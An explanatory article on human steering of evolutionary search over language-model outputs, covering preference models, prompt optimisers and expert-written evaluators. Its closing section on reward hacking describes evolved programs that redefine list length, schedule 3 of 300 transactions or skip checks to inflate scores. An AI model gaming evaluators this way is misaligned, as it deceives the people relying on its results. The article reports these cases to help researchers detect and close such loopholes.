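# Human steering of automated search over language model outputs

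## What is automated search over model outputs, and where can a person enter it?

In automated search over model outputs, a program has a language model generate many versions of a text, prompt or piece of code, keeps the better ones, and has the model generate variations on those. The program repeats this until a version is good enough or the budget runs out. The method comes from evolutionary computation, a branch of computer science that solves problems roughly as a breeder does, by selecting the better variants and producing new ones from them. Researchers have used it with language models to improve mathematical bounds, scheduling programs, travel plans and the wording of prompts.

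An automated search needs a way to decide which versions are better. Software decides when a computer can measure the relevant quality, such as a program's running time. Nobody has a good measure for the tone of a letter, so a person can read the versions and pick one. People can also write the goal, type instructions halfway through, or sign the result. How much effect they have depends heavily on the point at which they enter.

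### A letter in five rounds

In an invented example, a city housing office has to tell tenants in subsidised flats about a new rule. Tenants used to report their income once a year, but from 1 April they must report any change within 30 days. Those who report late may owe back rent, and anyone who disagrees with a new rent has 14 days to ask for a review.

A housing officer gives a language model these facts and asks for a clear one-page letter. The system produces eight drafts, she picks one, and the system produces eight variations on it. After five rounds, she has read forty drafts, and her fifth choice is the final letter.

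Round 1, openings of three of the eight drafts (invented excerpts):

- Draft 2: "Pursuant to the amended Housing Assistance Rules, recipients must notify the Office of any change in household income within 30 days."
- Draft 5: "From 1 April, please tell us within 30 days if your household's income goes up or down. Do not wait for your yearly review."
- Draft 7: "We are changing how we work out your rent. If you think we have got your new rent wrong, you have 14 days to ask for a review."

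She picks draft 5, because its first sentence tells the tenant what to do.

Round 2, three of the eight variations on draft 5 (invented excerpts):

- Draft 1: "Has your income changed? From 1 April, tell us within 30 days, online or by phone."
- Draft 4: "From 1 April, please tell us within 30 days if your household's income goes up or down. If you tell us late, you may owe back rent."
- Draft 8: "From 1 April, please let us know when your household's income changes, so that we can keep your rent fair."

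She picks draft 4. Draft 8 is arguably the friendliest, but it no longer includes the deadline. None of the eight mentions the right to a review, because draft 5 left it out and the model did not put it back.

### How the loop runs

Each draft is a candidate, and the candidates the system holds at a given moment form its population. One pass through the loop is a round, called a "generation" in evolutionary computation.

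A run begins with one or more starting candidates. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) applies Mind Evolution, a Google DeepMind method, to travel plans and meeting schedules. In this method, the model writes several first plans independently from the same task description. Other systems start from a single program that the user supplies.

The next step is variation, which makes new candidates from old ones. The system puts one or more existing candidates (the parents) into the model's prompt and collects what the model writes. In *Language Model Crossover*, Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues (2023) call this mutation when there is one parent and crossover when there is more than one. The housing letter uses only mutation, since the officer picks a single draft each time. Mind Evolution also prompts the model to write first as a critic, who lists the faults of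 the parent plans, and then as an author, who revises the plans.

The fitness function is whatever scores the new candidates, or chooses among them, to decide which survive. In Mind Evolution it is an evaluator, a program that computes a score, for instance by counting the meetings in a plan that clash with someone's schedule. In the housing office it is the officer, who is called the reviewer in that role. The drafts on her screen are the shortlist. Here the shortlist contains every draft, but many systems generate far more candidates than anyone could read.

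Selection uses judgements to decide which candidates become parents, meaning the ones from which new candidates are made. Systems differ in how strictly they select. *Feedback Descent* (2025) describes a loop that keeps one best text and replaces it only when a new version wins a comparison. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, drew parents from the top fifth of the population with probability proportional to score, so within this group a candidate scoring 0.8 became a parent twice as often as one scoring 0.4. Mind Evolution occasionally lets weak candidates become parents too, which keeps the population varied. The officer's procedure is about as strict as selection gets, since only one of eight drafts becomes a parent.

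The loop repeats until a stopping rule applies. Mind Evolution stops when a plan satisfies all the constraints, or after ten rounds of up to 80 candidates each. *Feedback Descent* also allows a run to end after a set number of rounds without improvement.

The second-round letters above resemble each other, which is probably normal for a search that is working well. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 language models as generators of new candidates on eight tasks. The successful runs made frequent small improvements close to candidates that already scored highly. Models that kept producing novel candidates did no better.

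### How search differs from asking once, picking once, and training

The simplest alternative to search is to ask the model for one answer and use it. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers independently, and a person or program picks the best one. In a search, early picks shape later candidates. Lee and colleagues compared all three on TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trip-planning problems with budgets and preferences stated in ordinary language. Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, solved 5.6% of the problems in one attempt and 55.6% with best-of-N sampling of up to 800 plans. With Mind Evolution, a search method also limited to 800 plans, it solved 95.6%.

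That gap does not appear everywhere. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, replayed 600 runs covering three evolutionary methods and five tasks. Because a variation prompt includes old candidates, one new candidate took about six times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process) as a fresh independent answer. With equal numbers of tokens, evolution beat independent answers by 5% or less on 12 of the 15 method-task pairs. It won by 23 to 28% on the other three, all of them the Heilbronn problem, a geometry puzzle where editing a good solution keeps improving it. These margins are lower bounds, since the evolutionary runs were still improving when the comparison stopped.

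Tokens are the wrong measure of a person's reading effort, since forty drafts take about as long to read whether or not they descend from one another. Oved and colleagues also report the comparison at equal numbers of candidates, and the advantage still stayed within 6% except on the Heilbronn problem. So it is far from obvious that five rounds of eight drafts beat one careful pick out of forty. The best argument for rounds is probably that the officer may find out what she wants by reading the early drafts and can then act on it in later rounds, whereas a scoring program applies the same standard in every round. None of these experiments had a human judge, so they don't test that argument.

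Training on human feedback is easy to confuse with search because it also starts from people comparing outputs. The standard version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses those comparisons to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which changes everything the model writes afterwards. Search does not change the weights. *PrefPO* (2026) takes pairwise comparison from this kind of training but uses it to improve the wording of a prompt, with a language model making the comparisons. The officer's five choices affect only one letter. A colleague who starts a new letter the next day gets the same model the officer started with, unless someone has fitted a preference model, a statistical model of the officer's past choices, and reuses it.

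### From biomorphs to language models

People were picking computer-generated variants by eye before language models existed. For his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*, the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote a program that drew branching, insect-like figures, which he called biomorphs. Nine numerical "genes" set the shape of each figure. Dawkins recalls in *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite* that the screen showed a parent in the middle with its mutated offspring around it. The user chose one offspring as the next parent, and the process repeated. The London Review of Books, reviewing *The Blind Watchmaker*, called this "a form of artificial selection", which is accurate because the program produced random mutations and the user selected among them as a breeder would. The housing letter example works the same way, with drafts instead of figures.

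In *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, Takagi (2001) surveyed about 250 papers and traced the field back to Dawkins. He defined interactive evolutionary computation as evolutionary computation "whose fitness function is replaced by a human user". Applications ranged from music to fitting hearing aids, where only the wearer can judge the sound. In one art program, the user picked favourites from 20 images and the software bred the next 20 from them. Takagi put the practical limit at 10 or 20 rounds because people get tired.

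In one study in the survey, people lit a computer-generated face to give a particular impression, either by hand or by interactive evolution. Evolution helped people with little or no experience, but experienced designers did not benefit significantly because they already knew what they wanted and could set the lights themselves. A housing officer who already writes good letters may not benefit much either.

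These systems could not easily breed prose, since a random change to a sentence usually ruins it. *Evolution through Large Models* (2022) addressed the same difficulty in computer code by using a language model to make the mutations, so that changes would come about "more like a human than a stochastic event". A short message, like those programmers attach to their edits, specified the kind of change to make. Meyerson and colleagues then showed that a general-purpose model needs only a few existing texts in its prompt. They treated whatever the model wrote next as the offspring, and this worked for English sentences and equations as well as for Python code. Their chronology lists one use of a large language model in evolutionary variation for 2022 and thirteen for 2023.

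It helps to separate two jobs in all of this. The innovator produces the variants, and the selector decides which of them have descendants.

| Process | Innovator | Selector |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | nature | nature |
| Dog breeding | nature | a person |
| Biomorphs | a program, at random | a person |
| Housing letter | a language model | a person |
| AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs | a language model | the user's evaluator |
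| A writing contest | people | people |

In the basic version of the housing letter, the officer only selects. The model writes every word, so a sentence it never writes cannot reach the tenants. If she types an instruction, she also does some of the innovating. A model can also do the selecting, in which case it is an LLM judge. *Evolution without an Oracle* (2025) presents this as a way to automate interactive evolutionary computation.

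### Where a person can enter

A person can enter the search at seven points, and the earliest may well matter most. Before a run starts, someone writes the goal and, if a program will do the scoring, the evaluator. An AlphaEvolve user, for example, provides a problem statement, an initial program, and an evaluation function that the system cannot modify (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*). Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found that this preparation can matter more than the choice of search method. On one mathematical problem, where lower is better, every method they tried improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 and got no further. After the researchers reformulated the problem, every method reached 0.3482. Expert advice in the prompt also matters. On a circle-packing problem, one system matched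 its best published result in all three runs with the advice, but in only one of three with most of it removed. The goal cannot enforce a requirement that its author forgot, so an evaluator that checks only reading level will pass a letter with no deadline in it.

A person can set where the search begins by supplying the first draft. If the officer starts from last year's letter, early drafts will probably resemble it, and later ones may too, since good searches tend to move in small steps. But the model can rewrite the whole letter, so she can't be sure that any particular sentence will survive.

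Choosing among candidates determines which draft later drafts are built from. The person adds no text and can only select whole drafts. When the officer chose draft 5 for its opening, she also gave up the paragraph about reviews in draft 7, though she hadn't decided against it. Her choice alone doesn't show the system whether she liked the first sentence or the length.

An injection, meaning a direct intervention in a running search, gets around some of this. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for steering the evolution of programs. Its Suggest command adds an expert's written advice to the prompt for the next mutation, and its Merge command combines two candidates. The officer could merge drafts 5 and 7 and ask for the opening of one and the review paragraph of the other. The model would read that request when writing the next draft but might not follow it,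 and in *EvoMaestro* the resulting program still goes through the same evaluation as any other.

EvoMaestro also has a Ban command, which bars a candidate from becoming a parent again. If the officer had bred from draft 8 and then noticed the missing deadline, a ban would keep the system from breeding from that draft again. But the ban applies only to that candidate, so the model can still use a different parent to produce another friendly letter without a deadline.

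A person can control how much searching happens by stopping the run or slowing it down. Liang and colleagues let the expert switch between running the search freely, pausing it after each round, and stepping through one candidate at a time. A pause helps only if the person uses it to look at the search or intervene. Stopping the run does not change the best candidate found so far.

The last point where a person can enter is approval of the final text. In some systems, people do little else. *Evolution & Foundation* (2026) describes an art system in which Google's Gemini model makes every selection, while the designer writes the prompts and judges the outcome. A person who approves the final text can block a bad letter, or repair it if she is also allowed to edit. The officer could restore the right to a review by adding one sentence, but she would have to notice that it was missing, and the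 drafts from her later rounds may contain nothing to remind her.

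## How do a reviewer's choices become a fitness signal?

The housing officer reads every draft herself, so when she picks draft 5, the system doesn't need an explanation of why she liked it. If the model wrote 200 drafts a round and she had time to read only eight, a program would have to choose those eight. To choose well, it would need to estimate how much she would like drafts she has never seen.

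A system can estimate fitness from a reviewer's choices in two ways. It can fit a preference model to the choices and use it to predict a score for each new candidate, or it can show the choices to a language model and have it write candidates closer to what she picked. Both involve a guess about her reasons, and the guess can be wrong.

### Picks, comparisons, rankings, ratings and comments

A reviewer can give as little as a single comparison, such as "draft 5 is better than draft 7". Picking one favourite out of eight drafts gives seven comparisons, because the favourite beats each of the others, but it doesn't rank those seven against each other. Ranking all eight drafts gives all 28 pairwise comparisons.

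Ratings also show how good each draft is and how far apart the drafts are. Scores of 9, 8 and 2 mean that two drafts are good and one is far behind, while scores of 3, 2 and 1 mean that all three are poor. A ranking would be the same in both cases. A written comment can give a reason or describe a letter that doesn't exist yet. For example, the officer can write "Keep this opening but put back the paragraph about reviews," which she couldn't express by picking, ranking or scoring the drafts in front of her.

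Many designers avoid ratings because people find it hard to use a scale consistently. *Preference-Guided Prompt Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* (Li, Liao and Holz, 2026) gives this as a reason for asking users only to choose. *LILO* (Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of medical images to support the claim that people judge more consistently when they compare pairs than when they score each item.

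Reviewers' rating scales also drift, with absolute ratings tending to rise in later rounds. In *Prompt-Optimized Music Generation* (Ohya, Ayedoun and Tokumaru, 2026), 15 students steered a music generator by rating ten short pieces per round from 1 to 10. To counter the drift, the researchers told the students to rate the pieces in each round against one another. Average ratings stayed roughly flat over the run, as one would expect from relative scores, so they can't be used to tell whether the music got better. The evidence that it did comes from a questionnaire in which 93% of the students agreed that the music had moved closer to their taste.

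Comparisons lose the same information and more. If the officer prefers draft 5 to draft 7, her choice doesn't show whether it was close or whether she would refuse to send either draft. Li and colleagues accept that a choice carries less information than a rating, but they assume the extra information is mostly noise. That seems plausible for judging the mood of a picture, but less so for checking whether a letter states the deadline.

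A rating needs interpretation too. In *Order Matters*, Song and Ahn (2025) search for the best word order in an image prompt, using scores from −10 to +10. Their system adds an image's whole score to every ordered pair of words in its prompt. If a user gives +6 to an image made from "red, dress, beautiful, woman", the system adds 6 to "red before dress", "red before beautiful" and the other four pairs, although perhaps only one of them affected the score. These errors should partly cancel out as scores accumulate, but that requires users to rate more images.

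### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual way to turn comparisons into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each candidate a utility, a number for how much the reviewer likes it, and predicts choices from the gap between two utilities:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

Two candidates with equal utility each have a 50% chance of being chosen. If their utilities differ by 1, the better one has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance. Because the model allows for the reviewer occasionally picking the worse candidate, a single odd choice doesn't ruin the estimates.

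Suppose drafts A and B both start with a utility of 0, and the officer picks A. The model had given A a 50% chance of being picked, so its prediction error was 0.5. The update multiplies this error by a step size, here 0.5, then adds the result to A's utility and subtracts it from B's. A rises to +0.25 and B falls to −0.25. The gap is now 0.5, which raises the predicted preference for A from 50% to about 62%. This update is one step of gradient ascent on the log of the probability that the model gave to her choice.

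The utilities move more when the model gave her choice a lower probability. If she picks A again, each utility moves by only 0.19, and the prediction for A rises to 71%. If she picks B instead, each utility moves by 0.31, and the prediction for A drops to 47%. The prediction isn't exactly 50% after one win each because the result of single-step updates depends slightly on the order of the choices. A system can avoid this by refitting the model to the whole history after every choice.

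The model's predictions depend only on the differences between utilities, so adding 10 to every utility has no effect on them, and a set of terrible drafts can have the same utilities as a set of excellent ones. The model also gives each draft a single number, so it can't represent circular preferences. For example, the officer might prefer draft 5 to draft 7 for its opening, draft 7 to draft 2 for its paragraph about reviews, and draft 2 to draft 5 for its legal precision. No set of utilities can reproduce all three preferences, and the best fit gives all three drafts the same utility. Circular preferences can also appear when the system treats several people as one reviewer.

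The most practical limitation is that only drafts the officer has compared have utilities. To rank drafts she hasn't read, the system needs a way to apply what it has inferred from one text to another.

### Preferential Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is a family of search methods for problems where each evaluation takes substantial time or effort, as it does when a person is the evaluator. Preferential Bayesian optimisation uses comparisons. Kobalczyk and colleagues credit Chu and Ghahramani (2005) with the statistical model and González and colleagues (2017) with the formal search method.

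The statistical model is a Gaussian process over utilities. It estimates the utility of every possible candidate, with a margin of uncertainty, and gives similar candidates similar estimates. For text, software can measure similarity with embeddings, long lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. When the officer prefers draft 5 to draft 7, the estimates rise for draft 5 and for drafts that resemble it, including unread ones. The uncertainty shrinks around the drafts she has compared and stays wide elsewhere. An S-shaped curve much like Bradley–Terry's links utilities to choices. The curve has an extra number, fitted to the data, for how erratic the reviewer's choices are.

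The search also needs a rule for choosing what to show next, called an acquisition function. Kobalczyk and colleagues use one that favours the pair whose better member has the highest expected utility. In an invented example, the model estimates draft A's utility at 1.0 and draft B's at 0.9, both with almost no uncertainty. Draft C has equal chances of −0.4 and 1.6, which average 0.6. Showing A with B gives an expected best of 1.0. Showing A with C gives 1.3, because the better draft is equally likely to be A at 1.0 or C at 1.6. So the rule pairs A with C, even though C has the lowest expected utility of the three.

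How much this rule matters seems to depend on whether it also determines which new candidates the search tries. In simulations by Kobalczyk and colleagues, eight rounds of search reached 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the rule picked the pairs for comparison, and 0.83 when the program picked them at random. In those simulations, the rule only decided which existing candidates to ask about, while a separate rule proposed new ones. A bad rule probably does more harm if the search can only try new candidates by including them in the pairs it shows, as in the method described next.

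### Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback

*Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2024) presented an early version of this approach for language models. Its method, APOHF, searches for a good prompt and only requires the user to describe the task and then repeatedly choose between two responses.

APOHF first has ChatGPT write a large pool of prompts, either from a few worked examples of the task or by rephrasing an initial prompt. It then repeats four steps. First, it trains a small neural network on all the user's choices so far, using the Bradley–Terry formula, to predict a prompt's utility from its embedding. Second, it selects the prompt with the highest predicted utility. Third, it selects a challenger by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each prediction, which favors prompts unlike those already shown. Fourth, the language model answers both prompts and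 the user picks the better answer. At the end, APOHF reports the prompt that now has the highest predicted utility among those it has shown.

The method scores each prompt by the user's judgment of its answers, so a poor prompt can win if it happens to produce one good answer. Lin and colleagues treat this as noise, along with the user's inconsistency.

The method beat three alternatives on 30 simple tasks, such as sorting words or giving antonyms. For antonyms, the best initial prompt was to add "un-" to each word, which was right 45% of the time. After ten choices, the method had found "provide the opposite of the given words", which was right 70% of the time. Other tasks took far longer. For judging whether a text is positive or negative, the selected prompt still scored zero after 60 choices and reached 90% only by the 120th. A person might tolerate making 120 choices between pairs of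 short answers, but probably wouldn't if each answer were a one-page letter.

A program, not a person, made these choices. It computed each prompt's accuracy, put the two accuracies into the Bradley–Terry formula, and drew a random winner with the resulting probability. The simulated user therefore matched the method's assumptions exactly, with preferences that were never circular and never changed. When the researchers made the choices noisier, APOHF's lead shrank, and with enough noise all the methods performed about equally. Picking the pairs at random also made the results clearly worse. The experiments show that the method can recover a stable preference from choices, but they did not test whether real users have stable preferences.

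The pool also limits APOHF. Li and colleagues point out that APOHF cannot write new prompts once the pool is made, so it can't serve a user whose wishes nobody anticipated at that point.

### APPO

Li and colleagues built a system that writes new prompts in every round and doesn't fit a preference model at all. It is called APPO, for Adaptive Preferential Prompt Optimization, and it generates images. The user types a first prompt that names the essential objects. A language model rewrites it in nine different styles, an image generator turns these into nine pictures, and the user clicks on one or more favourites. From then on, each round goes as follows:

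1. Retain. The prompts behind the chosen images go into the next round unchanged.
2. Align. A language model compares the chosen prompts with the rejected ones, taking earlier rounds into account, and writes a short account of what the user seems to like. It then rewrites rejected prompts to fit that account. These rewrites fill half of the remaining places, rounded down.
3. Expand. For the other places, a language model combines chosen prompts with each other and then mutates the results. The program keeps the ones that best balance closeness to the parents against variety.
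4. Adapt. The program measures how similar the aligned prompts are to the retained ones. If they are very similar, the search may be stuck, so the mutations become bolder. If they differ, the mutations stay small.
5. Check. A language model compares every new prompt with the user's original and restores any essential object that has gone missing.

If the user picks two images out of nine, the next round has two retained prompts, three aligned ones and four expanded ones. In an example from the paper, the user picks a rustic, sepia-toned crossroads, and the language model identifies a preference for vintage looks and golden light. One of the rejected prompts is for a whimsical watercolour village with a floral signpost. Its aligned version appears to be a village at golden hour, with painted flowers on a weathered wooden sign.

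In the published description of the fourth step, the text calls for larger mutations when similarity is high, but the formula in the pseudocode makes them smaller. The formula is probably a mistake, because the text fits the stated purpose, but anyone rebuilding the system would have to choose which to follow.

To find out which steps matter, Li and colleagues ran the system with simulated users, each of whom had a hidden target and always picked the images closest to it. They used 20 starting prompts, varied how detailed the first prompt and the target were, and ran 15 rounds. The full system improved on plain paraphrasing by 19.64%. Without the adaptive step the gain was 14.66%, without alignment 9.87%, and without expansion 9.38%. Two existing prompt optimisers gained 6.45% and 8.06%. So removing either alignment or expansion cut the gain by about half. The adaptive step helped only after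 six to eight rounds, and most of the real users had finished by then.

The user study had 16 participants, aged 24 to 28. Each used APPO and three other tools, once to reproduce a given image and once to make an image of their own choosing. PromptCharm is an editor that helps people revise prompts by hand. DSPy rewrites prompts in response to typed feedback. The third tool has users answer clarifying questions before it generates anything. With APPO, participants were satisfied after fewer than four rounds on average, compared with more than six for PromptCharm. DSPy took about as many rounds as APPO but considerably more time, because participants had to write feedback. Participants also reported less mental demand and effort with APPO than with any other tool.

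The tradeoff was expressiveness, which participants rated lower for APPO than for all three other tools when making their own image. The measure of success is also somewhat doubtful. Timing stopped when participants said they were satisfied, so the data look the same whether they got what they wanted or gave up on the finer points.

In two of the 32 APPO trials, the participant still wasn't satisfied after ten rounds. One participant wanted Jörmungandr, the serpent of Norse myth, but couldn't remember its name, and their selections never produced it. The other kept selecting images for one good feature each, hoping that the system would combine them. Each image also had features the participant didn't want, and the system couldn't distinguish these from the good ones. The housing officer had the same problem when she picked draft 5 for its first sentence.

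Li and colleagues tested APPO only on images, though they expect it to work on text too. They suggest showing fewer texts at a time, because people can take in nine pictures at a glance but need several minutes to read nine letters. Showing fewer would weaken the method considerably. With three letters per round and one pick, the next round would have one retained letter, one aligned letter and one that explores a new direction.

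APPO also assumes that the user's goal stays fixed for the whole task, and treats a changed goal as a new task. In the music study by Ohya and colleagues, however, 53% of the participants said the direction they wanted had changed while they used the system. If the officer also works out what she wants as she goes, her early choices are evidence about a goal she no longer has. Li and colleagues propose giving recent choices more weight, but haven't built this into APPO.

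### LILO

Written comments avoid some of these problems, because the officer can say that the opening was what she liked. A Gaussian process can't use written comments directly, so LILO (Language-in-the-Loop Optimization) uses a language model to translate them into a form it can use.

In each round, the program tries a batch of candidates. A language model then writes a couple of questions for the reviewer, about her goals or about particular results, and she answers in her own words. The language model then acts as an LLM judge, using everything she has written to label which result she would prefer in each pair, for up to 64 pairs per round in the main experiments. The Gaussian process treats these labels as noisy comparisons, and an acquisition function, not the language model, picks the next batch.

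One comment can settle many pairs. If the officer writes that no letter may omit the deadline, the model can label every pair in which only one letter has it. Kobalczyk and colleagues found that one written message per round could help as much as 8 to 16 comparisons early in a search. In longer runs, methods that used comparisons or exact scores caught up with LILO and sometimes overtook it. The model's labels were 85% accurate at first and more than 90% after more feedback. Having the model label pairs also worked better than having it score each result, so comparisons seem to work better than ratings for models too.

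The figure of 8 to 16 comparisons is probably too optimistic for real reviewers. The reviewer in these tests was another language model, whose prompt described the true utility function and gave the exact utility of every result. In one version of a test problem, the reviewer's opening message, which the researchers wrote in advance, stated the ideal value of every measure. LILO finished that version 0.19 ahead of the method that used comparisons (0.69 against 0.50). In two other versions, where the message gave thresholds or a general aim, the lead was only 0.03 and 0.02. A reviewer who can state her target exactly should write it down, but these tests provide little evidence about the harder case of a reviewer who can't.

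The method's good results don't seem to depend on Llama 3.3 both writing and interpreting the comments, since two other models interpreted them about as well.

LILO mostly tuned numerical settings, such as the thickness of car parts in a crash simulation. One experiment involved summaries of news articles, and LILO matched the best of the other methods there. But the search only adjusted four settings of the summarising model, including its randomness and maximum length. It did not create new summaries from earlier ones, so the experiment doesn't show that LILO could evolve the housing letter.

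### iPrOp, and what the reviewer can see

iPrOp (Li and Klinger, 2024) tries to help the reviewer evaluate the candidates, whereas the systems described so far try to infer what the reviewer thinks of them. It is designed for people who need a prompt that sorts texts into categories, such as tweets by emotion. The user uploads some labelled examples and describes the task. In each round, the system shows two prompts, each with a few sample predictions, the language model's explanations for them, and an F1 score (a standard measure of accuracy that balances false alarms against misses). The user picks a prompt, and the language model rephrases it for the next round.

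This gives the user more to base a choice on than the wording of the prompts. A prompt with a slightly lower score may be easier to read, or may make mistakes that matter less to this user. Li and Klinger did not run a user study, so it is unknown whether people weigh these things or just follow the score. In their evaluation, a program always picked the prompt with the higher F1 score, and scores on three datasets mostly rose over 15 rounds. This shows that the loop can improve prompts, but it doesn't test the explanations and human judgement that are the point of the system.

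iPrOp also differs from the others in how little it infers. It takes the pick at face value and builds no picture of the user's taste, so there is little to misread, but nothing carries over from earlier choices except the current prompt.

| System | Where it interprets the reviewer | What the reviewer can see of this | How the reviewer can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| APOHF | utilities predicted by a neural network | only the prompt it finally reports | by making more choices |
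| APPO | a language model's account of what the chosen prompts have in common | nothing in the user study, which hid the prompts | by making more choices |
| LILO | a language model's labels on pairs of results | only the questions it generates | by answering later questions |
| The music system of Ohya and colleagues | lists of words from pieces with high and low ratings | the final keywords | by giving more ratings |
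| iPrOp | hardly anywhere, since it only rephrases the chosen prompt | both prompts and their results | by picking differently, but not by editing |

Correcting a wrong guess by making more choices can be slow. Suppose the officer used APPO to find a prompt for her letter. In the first round she picked draft 5 over draft 7, and only draft 7 mentions the right to a review. A language model comparing the two could easily infer that she dislikes the paragraph about reviews, and steer later drafts away from it. APPO's final check might restore the point in the prompt, but it covers only prompts, and draft 5 left the point out even though the officer's prompt included it.

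She could fix this in seconds if the system showed her the sentence "prefers letters without a paragraph about reviews" and let her delete it. APPO already describes the user's taste in plain language, and LILO summarizes the reviewer's goals for its own use before it labels any pairs. Li and colleagues agree that letting users read and edit the prompts would have helped in their two failed trials. They hid the prompts to keep the work light, and they doubt that users can tell how a given phrase will change an image. That doubt applies less to letters, because the officer knows what a paragraph about reviews is for. None of the five systems, as tested, let reviewers see and edit what it had inferred about their preferences before the next round.

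## How do experts steer a search that a program scores?

Experts steer this kind of search mainly by writing the evaluator, a program that scores thousands of candidates nobody reads. The housing officer could do the same if she could define a good letter exactly. Mathematicians and engineers often can define what they want, because a computer can measure the size of a construction or the speed of a schedule. They can also correct the evaluator line by line, whereas reviewers could not edit what the systems that learn from choices had inferred. However, the search favours whatever the evaluator measures, which is often not quite what the expert meant.

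### What the expert writes

Bäuerle and colleagues describe three inputs to AlphaEvolve, of which the evaluation function gives the user the most reliable control. The initial program is usually a naive solution for the model to improve. The problem statement goes into the prompt for new candidates, but the model may not follow it, whereas the evaluation function scores every candidate.

Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, gives the simple example of placing a number of equal circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the circles are as large as possible. A candidate program proposes only the centres. The evaluator then works out the largest radius that fits, which is the smaller of the shortest distance from any centre to a wall and half the shortest distance between two centres.

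Suppose a program puts two circles at (0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.75). The wall distance is 0.25 and half the gap between the centres is about 0.35, so the score is the smaller of the two, 0.25. If the next program moves the centres to (0.3, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.7), the score rises to about 0.28. The evaluator doesn't score how a program places the circles, so the model can try any method.

Experts also influence the method by how they state the problem. For example, Google DeepMind's experts worked on the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal balls can touch a central ball. They got better results when they asked for a program that searches for an arrangement within a time limit than when they asked for the arrangement itself.

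Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found that specialists in a problem always did much better with it than other users. This is their impression from experience, not a controlled comparison, but they describe one experiment that they ran with and without a hint. The goal was to find a small Nikodym set, a set of points in a finite version of the plane that has to satisfy a condition about lines. The plane has q² points, and without hints AlphaEvolve found sets that left out roughly q log q of them. The researchers then told it that leaving out about q^1.5 points was possible, which is far more when q is large, but not how to do it. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and later matched it.

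### Revising the objective

Bäuerle and colleagues gave 11 mathematicians access to AlphaEvolve for three months. The mathematicians were faculty and senior researchers at universities in the United States and Europe, and some of them rarely wrote code. They created more than 2,300 experiments, or about 200 each. The interface included an assistant that drafted all three inputs from a short description, and a test stage that ran the evaluator using little compute before the user committed to a search that might take days. Bäuerle's team analysed interviews, messages and the experiments.

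The mathematicians usually ran more than one experiment on a problem. A typical participant started with short runs, changed the set-up after each, and moved on to runs of several days once the results looked sensible. Bäuerle and colleagues call this process intentmaking, meaning that users discover and refine their goal by experimenting with the system. One participant wrote a vague description because correcting the assistant's guess seemed easier than thinking everything through in advance.

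In one exchange in the study, a participant and a member of the AlphaEvolve team discussed how to revise an evaluator. The participant apparently wanted to cut every edge of a shape with as few hyperplanes (the higher-dimensional counterpart of straight cuts) as possible. The search easily found an obvious solution and then got stuck. The evaluator counted only complete solutions, so a candidate that used one fewer hyperplane and cut almost every edge scored no better than one that cut very few. The participant asked about partial scores, but worried that cutting 99% of the edges is a very different problem from cutting all of them. The team member suggested giving credit for near misses while setting a high penalty for each missed edge.

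The size of the penalty matters. Suppose the search minimises the number of cuts plus a penalty for each missed edge. If the penalty is 0.1, five cuts that miss one edge score 5.1, which is better than a complete solution with six cuts, so the search can end on something that isn't a solution. If the penalty is 2, the same five cuts score 7, which is worse than the complete solution but still better than five cuts that miss three edges, which score 11. The search can therefore progress towards a complete solution with five cuts, as long as the population keeps some candidates that aren't currently the best.

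Bäuerle and colleagues cite a paper by Bérczi among the outcomes of their study. Bérczi ran about ten experiments on each of three problems and used the early ones to improve the scoring and close loopholes. In one problem, a program receives copies of a network, each with a different point deleted, and has to reconstruct the original. He shuffled the labels on the copies so that programs couldn't infer the answer from their order, scored each program on several shuffles, and counted only the worst result. Early versions compared networks by a hash, a short code that two different networks can occasionally share. A program could have matched the code without matching the network, so he switched to exact comparison. The search then took about an hour to find a program that reconstructed all 896 networks in one test set.

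When an expert revises an evaluator, old and new scores no longer mean the same thing. In Bérczi's words, "changing the harness changes the meaning of the experiment", where the harness is the evaluator together with its test cases. An expert who tightens a rule halfway through has to rescore the old candidates before comparing them with the new ones. These mathematicians could revise unusually freely because they had no strict limits on computing. People who pay for each run would probably revise less, or think harder before the first one.

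### Reward hacking

Many revisions in the study were responses to reward hacking, in which a candidate raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. One mathematician reported that a program had created a new type of list and redefined what "length" meant for it. An evaluator that used the list's length to count the objects in a solution would then accept whatever number the program supplied. Georgiev and colleagues had a subtler problem when they needed a function to be positive everywhere but checked it only at selected points. A function can pass that test and still be negative between the points.

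Some exploits look like ordinary bugs. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), candidate programs chose which entries to keep in a language model's short-term memory when not all of them fit. One program left out the step that shortened the list, so it returned every entry, and the evaluator didn't check the list's length. The model need not have been trying to cheat, since selection rewards accidental exploits as readily as deliberate ones. The fix was to make the evaluator reject any list of the wrong length and then rerun the tests.

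Oved and colleagues audited the evaluators for five common test problems and found that three of them accepted programs that skipped most of the task. In a transaction-scheduling problem, the winning program appeared to be 5.06 times as good as the best result from independent sampling, but it had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. When the researchers required programs to schedule all 300, the advantage of the search method that produced it fell to a factor of 1.02.

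Selection also spreads an exploit once it appears, because high-scoring candidates become parents. In the worst scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, so a user who checked the top 20 would have seen only programs that used it.

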